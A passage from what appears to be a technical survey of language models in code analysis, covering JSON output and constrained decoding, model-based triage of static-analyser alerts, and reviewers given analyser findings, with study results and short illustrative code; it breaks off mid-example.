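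The combined tool's recall of 99.9% is surprisingly high. In a pilot test on ten files with 56 violations, the same model at the same temperature had a recall of 88%, and Dodor and Lopes do not explain the improvement. If the people marking the output added violations to their list after the model flagged them, the measured recall would be too high, but the paper does not describe such a step. People also write contest programs in a hurry, so run-together names may be more common there than in professional code.

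The model's reports cost about four cents per file. When Dodor and Lopes ran the tool ten times on the same ten files, the text of its violation reports was on average 92% similar between runs. The similarity fell to 55% when they included the model's optional readability advice, which users can switch off. The tool also stores its answer for each file, so an unchanged file gets the same report again at no cost.

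A model's advantage is much smaller when it has to check layout as well. *A Study of Large Language Models in Detecting Python Code Violations* (Mohammed Salih and Sarhan) compared six models with the linters Pylint and Flake8 on 75 short Python programs. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.81, against 0.79 for Flake8. Claude's precision was 99%, but it missed 31% of the violations. The 27 types of violation included missing type hints and too few comments on complex logic, which Flake8 does not check by default. The models did better on documentation and design than on consistent style, so Flake8 would probably have scored higher than them on layout rules alone. These models are from early 2025 and newer ones may miss less, but a formatter already handles layout in a fraction of a second.

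### Three faults in one record

Suppose that a model has to copy a receipt into JSON, a common text format for data. The receipt is for order 1182, with a mug at £4.50 and delivery at £3.20. The model writes this record:

```json
{
  "order": 1182
  "item": "mug",
  "price": "4.50",
  "delivery": 2.30
}
```

The comma after `1182` is missing, the price is text rather than a number, and the delivery charge is wrong. Python's JSON parser stops with the message `Expecting ',' delimiter`. It reports the error on line 3, where the next field begins, although the comma belongs at the end of line 2. The other two faults stay hidden until someone adds the comma.

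The schema for these records might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["order", "item", "price", "delivery"],
  "properties": {
    "order": {"type": "integer"},
    "item": {"type": "string"},
    "price": {"type": "number"},
    "delivery": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  }
}
```

A validator for Python would now report that `'4.50' is not of type 'number'`. It would still accept the wrong delivery charge, because finding that error requires comparing the record with the receipt. If the record also had a total, a short program could add up the amounts and detect a mismatch, but it could not identify which amount was wrong. The same limits apply to Terraform and Kubernetes files, which can satisfy their schemas and still describe the wrong server.

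*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models produce valid records and how often the values are right. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 texts extracted from PDF pages and 115 meeting transcripts. An answer passed the JSON check if it parsed and satisfied the schema. Value accuracy was the share of values that exactly matched the correct answer, and an answer that failed the JSON check scored zero.

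All 21 models exceeded 84% on the JSON check, but none exceeded 80.4% on value accuracy. These overall figures come mostly from the Wikipedia passages, and the models did much worse on the other texts:

| Source text | Model with the best value accuracy | Value accuracy | Same model on the JSON check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| PDF pages | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
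| Meeting transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 passed the JSON check almost every time, yet fewer than half of its answers were right in every field.

Some of the counted errors are harmless. "United States" scores zero where the expected answer is "American", and so does a list with the right items in a different order. On the transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 46% instead of 24% under a softer measure that gives credit for shared words. Other errors would mislead anyone who used the data. In one meeting, the participants set the target age for a product at 15 to 35, and a model recorded it as 25 to 35.

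Singh and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, and stronger models have appeared since, so current scores are probably higher. The researchers appear to work for the company that makes Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall among the 21 models.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding moves the parser's and the validator's checks into generation. Before the model starts, a program turns the schema into a grammar that records, for every point in the output, what may come next. Each token then takes four steps:

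1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The decoder sets the probability of each token that the grammar forbids at this point to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It chooses a token and moves to the next point in the grammar.

For an allowed token, the new probability is therefore

P_constrained(token) = P(token) / Z

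Suppose the model has just written `"price": ` and gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.60, the digit 4 a probability of 0.36 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.04. The schema requires a number, so the decoder blocks the quotation mark, which would have started a text value. The remaining probabilities add up to Z = 0.40, so the probability of the digit 4 rises to 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90. After `"delivery": `, however, the digits 2 and 3 are both allowed, so the decoder leaves the odds between them unchanged.

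A strict schema can force an error. If a receipt showed no delivery charge, the schema above would still make the model write a number. Allowing the value `null`, which stands for missing data, would avoid this.

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constrained decoding, 79% to 100% of outputs satisfied the schema, depending on the model. With it, all of them did. In a receipt task, two models wrote prices as text, such as `"4.98"`, and constrained decoding eliminated this error.

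The constraint did not help Qwen3-0.6B with a task that called for a web search and an email. The model requested only the search, with or without the constraint, and the schema accepted this because it required only one action. Llama-3.2-1B requested both actions under the constraint and got full marks, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." These examples are more informative than the averages because each model had only 14 tasks, so one task accounts for about seven percentage points.

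The extra computation is modest with recent software. Chavan found that XGrammar prepared each schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines, an older program, took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and nearly 20 seconds for the most complex one. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports that two 8-billion-parameter models took 1.05 to 1.27 times as long to generate output with a JSON constraint as without one.

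### Whether the constraint lowers accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Verma compared answers when the prompt only requested a format with answers when the decoder also enforced it. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) and *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison. In the table, B stands for a billion parameters.

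| Study | Models | Task | Correct, format requested | Correct, format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | three models, 0.5B–1.7B | short invented problems | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Ray | Qwen2.5-3B | short invented problems | 39.0% | 23.7% |
| Verma | Qwen3-8B | school mathematics | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Verma | Llama-3.1-8B | school mathematics | 80.5% | 55.2% |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b | school mathematics | 79.5% | 75.1% |
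| Lee and colleagues | six open models, 3B–32B | mathematics, science and logic | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | joining the last letters of words | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | joining the last letters of words | 86.8% | 89.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues also argue mathematically that the constraint does not make a correct answer less likely if it allows every token of that answer. The decoder divides each allowed token's probability by a Z that is never more than 1, so none of these probabilities falls. The probability of the whole answer is their product, so it can only rise or stay the same.

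The argument assumes that the model has done the same reasoning in both cases. It doesn't hold if the model has to reason inside a JSON field, because the constraint can then change the reasoning. In the experiments in the table's last two rows, the models reasoned freely, and the constraint applied only when a second model extracted the answer. That constraint also required exactly four letters for a puzzle with four words, which gave the decoder information about the answer as well as the format. Most of the improvement in the study came from restrictions of this kind.

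The scoring rules explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it is not in the required format. Lee and colleagues look for the answer in the text even when the format is broken, so using the constraint to repair the format does not raise the score.

Ray reports both scores for the three smallest models. When the prompt only requested JSON, 19.7% of answers were correct, and 12.0% were both correct and usable by software. With the constraint, 11.0% were correct, and all of those were usable. The constraint lowered the share of correct answers by 8.7 points and the share that were both correct and usable by 1.0 point. The second figure matters more to developers whose software cannot read broken JSON.

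Requesting a format can also lower accuracy before the decoder enforces anything. Lee and colleagues found that the request lowered open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. By contrast, Verma found that requesting JSON improved the results of two models by 4 to 6 points, though it lowered those of Llama-3.1-8B by 3.4. Enforcement then lowered results by between 1 and 25 points.

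The two studies' results differ even for Qwen3-8B, which both tested. On competition mathematics, Lee and colleagues measured a loss of 9 points from requesting JSON and nearly 16 once the decoder enforced it. On easier school problems, Verma measured a gain of 4 points from the request and a loss of 1 from enforcement. Problem difficulty may matter, but the studies also used different prompts and software, so the cause is unclear. Anyone using constrained decoding on a small open model should measure results with and without enforcement on their own task.

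In a test of calendar requests, Ray found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct bookings fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the decoder enforced the schema, although the model produced valid JSON every time with or without the constraint. In nearly all the failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a booking for 180 minutes.

Masking alone does not easily explain this result. If the prompt is the same and the decoder always takes the most probable token, masking should not change an output that already fits the grammar. The decoding software may have enforced something that the validator ignored, such as the order of the fields or the spaces between them. The result is a good reason to test the complete system, but it is weak evidence that schemas themselves make answers worse.

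Some commercial models seem to handle formats better. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost no accuracy when the decoder enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON, but its mathematics score fell by 59 points when the decoder enforced XML, because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. These commercial models are small, and the largest open model in the four studies had 32 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about today's strongest models.

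A grammar can restrict which answers a model can give, as well as their format. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) asked Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to choose one of ten tools, or "None" if no tool suited the request. Restricting the output to those eleven answers, including "None", improved accuracy on requests that needed a tool. But on requests where "None" was correct, accuracy fell clearly in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. Such errors would make a system call an irrelevant tool, such as a weather service for a legal question.

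Letting the model solve the problem before the format constraint begins avoids much of the accuracy loss. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format, which improved accuracy by 6.8 points on average over doing both at once. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested switching on the constraint within a single response, once the model has finished reasoning, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

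### Validating afterwards and asking for a repair

The alternative is a feedback loop in which a validator checks the model's output and returns any errors to the model. For the receipt, the model would receive the error `'4.50' is not of type 'number'` and could correct that field. This works with any model, including one whose interface does not offer constrained decoding. The validator can also apply rules that are hard to express in a grammar, such as checking that the amounts add up to the total.

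Retrying is more reliable with the alert, because the alert prompts the model to write something different. Chavan found that small models tended to repeat the same format faults even when the temperature changed, so further attempts without the alert may fail in the same way.

A repair can also introduce new errors. An ordinary program can turn `"4.50"` into a number without a model or any other information. But filling in a missing delivery charge requires the receipt, and a model that sees only the broken record and the alert would have to guess. Sending the receipt again makes each repair more expensive. A program can compare the record before and after the repair to confirm that fields with no alert have not changed.

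For most uses, constrained decoding is the more efficient way to get valid JSON, since it adds little time and needs no further calls. Its main disadvantage is that it can hide failures. In Ray's main test, 38.5% of the unconstrained outputs were invalid, so software would have rejected them. With the constraint, almost every output was valid, and the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Neither a validator nor a repair request would catch those errors.

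Validation is still worthwhile after constrained decoding. When Singh and colleagues turned on schema enforcement for three commercial models processing the meeting transcripts, the share of valid answers rose from 86% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 77% to 87% for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 87% to 81% for GPT-5.4. A response that reaches its length limit can end in the middle of a record, which may account for some of the invalid answers. Value accuracy changed by no more than about three points for any model.

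### Reviewing the values

Once the format is guaranteed, a reviewing model can concentrate on the record's content. It needs the source document, because nothing in the receipt record suggests that 2.30 is wrong. It can look for three kinds of error that can pass schema validation: values that differ from the source, details that the source does not support, and items missing from the record. In an example of an unsupported detail from Singh and colleagues, the source text described someone as a country music artist and a model wrote "American country music artist".

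An ordinary program can do part of this comparison by searching the source for each value in the record. It would catch a 2.30 that isn't on the receipt, or a 180 that isn't in the request for a 30-minute meeting. It would miss an incorrect delivery charge of 4.50, because that number is on the receipt as the price of the mug. It would also wrongly flag facts that the record states in different words from the source. A model is more useful for these cases, and for judging whether an email consisting of "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." serves its purpose.

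While preparing the benchmark's own answers, Singh and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check records that people had already reviewed. The model flagged missing fields, wrong types and unsupported values. Samples of the Wikipedia records still had errors in about 3% of cases, but the model's contribution is unknown without the error rate before its review. The experiments on constrained decoding also do not measure how many wrong values a reviewing model would catch.

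A reviewer can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to find, especially if the same model wrote the record and misread an ambiguous passage. As a precaution, two different models can extract the data separately, and a program can compare the fields. A person then needs to check only the fields that differ, although errors that both models make will still get through.

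## Using a model to sort an analyser's alerts

When a model sorts an analyser's alerts, it may hide an alert, move it down the list or only advise the developer, who decides. The better systems remove most false positives, but many also dismiss some real bugs.

### From an alert to a verdict

Triage starts from the alert, which includes the path from source to sink if a taint analyser raised it. The triage program collects the code needed to check this path, such as the function containing the flagged line, the functions that call it, and the definitions of types and constants. The model then works out whether the dangerous value can reach the sink. If the path passes through `if` statements or loops, this includes checking whether the path conditions (the conditions for following the path) can all hold in the same run.

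The model's verdict is typically "real", "false positive" or "unknown". Hiding an "unknown" alert would be risky, so cautious systems keep it for a person to review. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) also keeps every alert in a batch if the model times out or returns an unreadable answer. These precautions do not help when the model is confidently wrong. An incorrect alert may itself influence the verdict, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that evaluations of triage systems do not measure this effect separately.

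### A safe value from a tainted map

The map example that Xiong and Zhang use comes from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java test cases with known answers. In shortened form, the program does this:

```java
String input = request.getHeader("BenchmarkTest00171");
Map<String, String> values = new HashMap<>();
values.put("keyA", "a_Value");
values.put("keyB", input);
String chosen = values.get("keyA");
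Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + chosen);
```

CodeQL and Semgrep both report a command injection. A reviewer can dismiss the alert in five steps:

1. The visitor controls `input`, because it comes from a request header.
2. The map holds a constant under `keyA` and the visitor's text under `keyB`.
3. The two keys are different, so storing `input` does not replace the constant.
4. Nothing else changes the entry under `keyA`, so `chosen` is always `a_Value`.
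5. The program therefore always runs `echo a_Value`, whatever the header contains.

If the fifth line fetched `keyB` instead, the alert would be real. The two analysers would report both versions.

This program has no branches, so it has no path conditions. Another OWASP test uses the visitor's text in a database query only if (7 × 18) + 106 is 200 or less. The sum is 232, so the query always receives a constant. Given a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 reported an SQL injection. When it worked as an agent, it calculated the sum in Python and dismissed the alert.

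### Single prompts, path-by-path checks and agents

Triage systems differ mainly in how they gather and check the evidence. LLM4SA, a system from 2024, uses one prompt. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this prompt contains the alert and the whole chain of functions from source to sink. The model explains what the code does and then labels the alert. This is quick, but the model has to work through every condition in a single answer.

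Du and colleagues' own system, LLM4PFA, checks the path one function at a time:

1. It finds the branches and loops that determine whether execution can get through the function, including any early exits that the program must not take.
2. For each condition, a model works out which values the variables can have. It can fetch the code of other functions if the condition depends on them.
3. The model translates the conditions into formulas for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
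4. If they cannot, no run of the program can follow the path, and the system dismisses the alert. Otherwise it moves on to the next function.

One of their examples is a CodeQL alert about the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. CodeQL reported that the program might use the pointer `tun_info` while it was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. The relevant conditions are:

- `tun_info` is null (the assumption behind the alert)
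- `connected` and `md` are both true only if `tun_info` is not null
- the program uses `tun_info` only if `connected` and `md` are both true

These conditions contradict each other, so the alert is a false positive. Z3 can prove such a contradiction reliably, but the result is only reliable if the formulas it receives represent the path correctly. LLM4PFA dismissed one real kernel bug because it had extracted the path's conditions incorrectly.

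Du and colleagues compared the two systems on 364 alerts from the Linux kernel and two other large C projects, using the small model GPT-4o-mini. LLM4PFA removed 72% of the false positives about null pointers, against 51% for LLM4SA. For buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its storage, LLM4PFA removed 86% and LLM4SA removed 26%. LLM4PFA dismissed 3 of the 45 real bugs. All 45 were null-pointer bugs, so the experiment doesn't measure how often either system would dismiss a real bug of another type.

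LLM4PFA removed 71% of CodeQL's false null-pointer alerts when it fetched the code of other functions, but only 26% when it did not.

LLift, an earlier system, handles alerts about variables that kernel code may read before setting. The model checks whether a called function always sets the variable. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (2023), LLift reported 26 of 1,000 randomly chosen alerts as bugs, and 13 of them were real. This 50% precision does not measure how many real bugs LLift missed among the other 974 alerts.

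Xiong and Zhang examined 256 OWASP cases to see what agents gain from searching the repository. In each case, an agent had correctly dismissed an alert that the same model accepted when given a single prompt. In about half of them, the agent had opened a file other than the test program. In one case, what looked like visitor input came from a helper class that always returned the word "bar".

### The hours at stake at Tencent

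Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested triage on advertising software at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Of the 433 alerts they collected from Tencent's own analyser, 328 were false positives and 105 were real bugs. The true share of false positives was probably higher, above 90%, because the researchers had to leave out many records with incomplete code.

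Developers at Tencent check every alert, which takes about 10 minutes. A second reviewer then spends another 10 minutes on each alert that the developer judged false. If the reviewers judge every alert correctly, the 433 alerts take this long:

first check: 433 × 10 minutes = 72 hours

second check: 328 × 10 minutes = 55 hours

total: 127 hours

About 109 of these hours are spent on false positives. Du and colleagues tested LLM4SA and LLM4PFA with four models, running each query three times and taking the majority verdict.

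| Model | LLM4SA: false positives removed | LLM4SA: real bugs dismissed | LLM4PFA: false positives removed | LLM4PFA: real bugs dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 16% | 98% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89% | 28% | 94% | 12% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 96% | 35% | 98% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 14% | 95% | 14% |

A basic prompt did much worse, removing 26% to 52% of the false positives and dismissing 16% to 38% of the real bugs.

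With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA would leave about 20 false positives and 92 real bugs for people to check. Checking them would take about 22 hours instead of 127, but LLM4PFA would wrongly dismiss about 13 real bugs. GPT-4o removed about 13 more false positives than Claude but also dismissed about 13 more real bugs, which seems a bad trade-off.

Counting only how many dismissals were correct can hide the loss of real bugs. Of the alerts that LLM4PFA dismissed with Claude, 96% were false positives. That figure is high partly because false positives were so common to begin with, and a tool can reach it while still dismissing one real bug in eight.

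The price is unlikely to deter a company. The techniques cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per alert on average. Running LLM4PFA on all 433 alerts would cost about $52 with Claude Opus 4 and about $1 with DeepSeek-R1.

No version of LLM4PFA kept 90% of the real bugs, the share Tencent expects, so Du and colleagues suggest using a model in place of one round of review. If developers checked every alert once and the model replaced only the second reviewer, the work would take 72 hours. The model alone could not dismiss an alert, although it might fail to catch some of the developers' mistakes.

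Other companies may get weaker results. Du and colleagues note that most of the alerts at Tencent involved only short pieces of code. The alerts on which every method failed were in functions that averaged 96 lines longer than those in the dataset as a whole.

### Agents on test programs and recent code

Xiong and Zhang compared three agent frameworks, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, each with three models. They first ran four analysers on the OWASP Benchmark, and at least one raised an alert on 98.3% of the benchmark's 1,325 safe programs. The table shows the share of safe programs still reported as vulnerable after triage.

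| Model | Single prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

Working as an agent helped Claude most and made DeepSeek slightly worse. In 145 cases, DeepSeek correctly dismissed the alert when given a single prompt but accepted it when working in SWE-agent. By then it was looking for any flaw instead of checking the alert, and its explanations often cited other possible problems, such as error messages that reveal too much or missing cookie settings.

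The OWASP programs are artificial and have been public for years, but Xiong and Zhang found no sign that the models had memorised the answers, since all three guessed at chance level when given only a test's name. They also sampled 50 CodeQL alerts from five C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous testing service for open-source software. They took each version of the code from just before a fix that was made 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. Two people labelled 22 of the alerts false and 28 real.

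| Set-up with Claude Sonnet 4 | False positives removed, of 22 | Real problems dismissed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Single prompt plus the files SWE-agent had opened | 8 | 1 |
| LLM4SA's instructions plus the flagged file | 17 | 9 |
| SWE-agent | 21 | 1 |

Giving the model the same files as the agent did not help, so the agent's advantage seems to come from searching and reasoning in steps. When the researchers stopped the agent from opening other files, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. Every correct answer it lost changed to "unknown".

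The result is good evidence that triage works on alerts whose labels the model cannot have memorised, although it may have seen older versions of the code. But the sample is small, and some of the alerts were about unused variables, which are much easier to check than vulnerabilities. In one, the agent only had to find that a variable declared on line 272 was used on line 336.

### Real vulnerabilities dismissed

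Xiong and Zhang also ran their best OWASP configuration, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, on the benchmark's vulnerable programs. It completed 1,411 cases and wrongly dismissed 314 of them, or 22%. The rate depended heavily on the type of weakness:

| Weakness | Real cases dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie sent without protection | 50% |
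| Trust boundary violation (the program mixes trusted and untrusted data) | 77% |
| Weak encryption | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

Weak encryption, weak hashing, trust boundary violations and unprotected cookies account for about 290 of the 314 mistakes. The agent can trace an injection flaw from untrusted text to a dangerous operation. An outdated encryption method has no such path, and the agent may treat the alert as advice on good practice or assume a protection that does not exist. A team could let the model decide which injection alerts to hide and have a person review the other types.

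Ameen and colleagues had much better results with weak encryption on the same benchmark, reaching an F1 of 99.6%. Overall, their system reduced Semgrep's false positives from 560 to 64 and lowered recall by only 3.1%. Their prompt names the type of weakness, but the two studies also used different models and analyser settings, so the prompt may not be the main reason for the better results on weak encryption.

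On real Java projects, removing more false positives often meant dismissing more real problems. Xiong and Zhang tested 50 CodeQL alerts from these projects, 31 false and 19 real. GPT-5 in OpenHands had the highest rate of removing false positives, 93.3% (28 of 30 in the runs that finished), but it also dismissed 12 of 18 real problems. DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands dismissed none of the 19 real problems but removed only 12 of the 31 false positives. Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands removed 21 false positives and dismissed two real problems.

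### A convincing but wrong dismissal

A dismissal is harder to justify than a confirmation. One harmful input is enough to confirm a bug, while a correct dismissal means that no input can trigger it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, illustrate the difficulty with a bug from an Android audio driver. A simplified version looks like this:

```c
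/* count is a 64-bit number that an attacker can choose */
if (control->count > 16)
    return -EINVAL;
int n = control->count;              /* n has only 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = control->values[i];   /* items has places 0 to 15 */
```

The loop is safe if `n` is 16 or below, but the check doesn't guarantee this. An attacker can send −4,294,967,279, which passes the check because it is less than 16. Converting it to 32 bits then discards the upper half of the number and leaves 17, so the loop writes to `items[16]`, just past the end of the array. Both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had overlooked this bug.

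Li and colleagues' system, EVIDENT, leaves the decision to a second static analyser, Frama-C/Eva. The model writes a small C program, called a harness, that sets up the code around the alert so that Eva can examine it without the rest of the kernel. Eva then considers every value that each input could have. The model must not narrow the inputs, since assuming that `count` lies between 0 and 16 would hide the bug. Automatic checks reject a harness that narrows the inputs or skips part of the reported path. EVIDENT dismisses an alert only if the harness passes these checks and Eva proves that the error cannot occur in it.

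Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 kernel-driver alerts, 160 false and 40 real. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier triage system, and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. All three systems used GPT-5.5.

| System | Final decision | False positives removed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, instructed to avoid dismissing real bugs | model | 123 | 11 |
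| BugLens | model | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | analyser | 102 | 0 |

Asking Codex to be careful kept seven more real bugs on the list and one more false positive, so the instruction is worth including. Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs. BugLens had the highest overall accuracy, 76.5% against EVIDENT's 71.0%, but accuracy counts dismissing a real bug and keeping a false positive as equal errors.

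The researchers also gave Eva's results to GPT-5.5 and let it make the final decision. The model removed 98 false positives, four fewer than EVIDENT, and dismissed four real bugs. In three of those cases, it made mistakes about how C handles integers.

Despite the result of zero out of 40, the true rate at which EVIDENT dismisses real bugs could be as high as about 7%. Li and colleagues developed the harness checks on the same 200 alerts, although with a different model, so a test on new code would be stronger. EVIDENT takes about 10 minutes and costs about $0.50 per alert, which makes it slower than the methods tested at Tencent. It also needs a detailed path from the first analyser.

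### Repeating the verdict

Running the model several times can catch verdicts that depend on chance. Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, tested two ways to do this. A consistency check compares the verdicts from several runs. In a reasoning evaluation, the model reads the arguments from several runs before choosing a verdict.

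They tested three mid-tier reasoning models, o4-mini and two sizes of gpt-oss, on three collections of test programs (Juliet, SV-COMP and FormAI). With these techniques, the models kept at least 98% of the real bugs and dismissed at least 94.8% of the false positives in every collection. The consistency check was enough for Juliet and SV-COMP, while the FormAI results are from using both techniques.

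The Juliet result is the least convincing because o4-mini could often identify the original test case even after the researchers had removed identifying details. Klieber and colleagues therefore rely mainly on FormAI, for which they used their own unpublished labels. FormAI programs are short and AI-generated, so the result may not hold for code like the kernel drivers.

Requiring three matching verdicts before dismissing an alert reduces the chance of losing a real bug from 10% to 0.1%, if the model wrongly dismisses that bug in 10% of runs and the runs are independent. Repetition does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Li and colleagues ran each system three times and took the majority verdict, and the systems that let GPT-5.5 decide still dismissed 11 to 18 real bugs.

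Requiring repeated runs to agree also leaves more false positives for people to check. If the model correctly dismisses a false positive in 90% of independent runs, three runs will all dismiss it only 73% of the time.

Running code can provide more independent evidence. Klieber and colleagues had a model write programs to trigger the reported flaws, and a validity check rejected every program aimed at a false positive. A valid trigger is therefore a strong reason to keep an alert, but the lack of one is only a weak reason to dismiss it, because the model may have failed to find the right input. *VulnSAGE* (2026) also tries to reproduce a flaw at run time after a model has judged it real.

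### The limit set by the analyser

Because triage only removes alerts, final recall cannot exceed the analyser's own recall:

final recall = analyser's recall × share of real alerts kept

Perfect triage would leave Snyk Code's recall in VulnBench 2.0 at 82%. If triage kept 88% of the real alerts, as LLM4PFA did with Claude at Tencent, final recall would be about 73%. Semgrep reported none of the known vulnerabilities in the WordPress experiment, so triage could not have recovered any of them.

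Triage can raise this limit indirectly by making noisier analysis practical. A team could switch on broad rules that would otherwise produce too many false positives, or combine the alerts from several analysers, as Xiong and Zhang did. The extra alerts would include more real bugs, but the gain would depend on how many of those bugs the model dismissed.

### Explaining an alert without judging it

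A model can also help with triage by explaining alerts and leaving the verdict to a person. Du and colleagues report that models' explanations at Tencent reduced the time to check an alert from about 10 minutes to about 3. At that rate, a person could check all 433 alerts in about 22 hours instead of 72. The study does not describe a controlled comparison of these times, so the saving is uncertain.

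*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, a tool that uses an agent to explain an analyser's alerts. The agent must look up the rule behind an alert and read the code at the start and end of the reported data path before writing an explanation. It then describes the problem, its possible effects and a fix, with links to the code. The analyser's original message remains available, and the agent cannot change the code or decide whether the alert is real. *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports*, by Mamede, Campos and colleagues, also proposes turning raw analyser output into reports for developers who are not security specialists.

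Explanations can also mislead. In an earlier study with 20 participants, Johnson and colleagues found that their prototype sometimes explained false positives as if they were real vulnerabilities. Its fixed format required a cause and a fix even when there was no problem. The prototype was given only the alert message and a short piece of code, so the later version also reads the rule and searches the project.

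Johnson and colleagues then had 24 people use both the new version and an older, single-prompt version. The odds of proposing a correct fix were 2.6 times higher with the new version, and its usability score was 85.0 out of 100, up from 77.3. The study found no clear difference in how accurately or quickly people judged whether alerts were real, but it was too small to rule one out. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot confirm the time saving reported at Tencent.

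Participants did not trust the new explanations more than the old ones. In interviews, they said they based their trust on their own reading of the code and valued the links for getting them to the code quickly. They wanted the tool to find and explain problems but leave the verdict and the fix to them.

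## Giving a model reviewer the analyser's findings

During triage, a model judges only the problems that an analyser has reported. A model can instead search the code for problems itself, with the analyser's findings as extra information. Correct findings helped a small model comment on code changes but barely improved larger models' judgements about vulnerabilities. Incorrect findings can do real harm, especially when they wrongly indicate that code is safe.

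### Training data, prompt or merged review

In *Combining Large Language Models with Static Analyzers for Code Review Generation*, Jaoua, Ben Sghaier and Sahraoui (2025) compared three ways of adding static analysis to a model that comments on code changes. They used CodeLlama-7b, a small open model they had trained on past code reviews, and two analysers, Checkstyle and PMD. PMD looks for common mistakes and poor design in Java as well as style faults.

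One method retrained CodeLlama on an equal mix of comments from the analysers and from CodeLlama itself, using only those that a larger model, Llama3-70B, rated above 8 out of 10. Another put the analysers' comments in CodeLlama's prompt when it reviewed a change. The simplest added the analysers' comments to CodeLlama's finished review.

The test covered 1,245 code changes. Two people judged the accuracy of the reviews for a tenth of the changes, and Llama3-70B judged all of them. Llama3-70B also ranked the five reviews of each change by how many of the problems they covered.

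| Review | Accuracy | Coverage rank among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Analysers alone | highest | mostly fourth or fifth |
| CodeLlama alone | lower | most often fourth |
| Analysers' comments in the training data | similar to CodeLlama alone | first for 49% of changes, but often last |
| Analysers' comments in the prompt | better than CodeLlama alone | first or second for 70% of changes |
| Merged reviews | similar to CodeLlama alone | most often third |

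In one change, a programmer stored the current time in a variable called `v` and used it as an account's identifier. The analysers flagged only the short name. With that comment in its prompt, CodeLlama suggested the name `currentTimestamp` and added that a random identifier might be more robust. With merging, the model cannot respond to an alert in this way. One merged review reported an unused import and also praised it as a "good addition".

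The rankings call for some caution because the test changes came from the collection that Llama3-70B had already filtered, so they probably included few wrong or irrelevant alerts. A high coverage rank also doesn't mean a review is correct. The top-ranked review of the change with `v` suggested removing a keyword so that subclasses could override the constructor, which Java never allows.

### True and false notes about the same code

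In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao tested what happens when an analyser's findings are wrong. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that attaches notes to risky operations, such as array accesses and divisions. Each note lists what the function's own checks guarantee at that point and what they do not. The functions came from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities in which each vulnerable function has a repaired version.

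One of the vulnerable functions, in simplified form, does this:

```c
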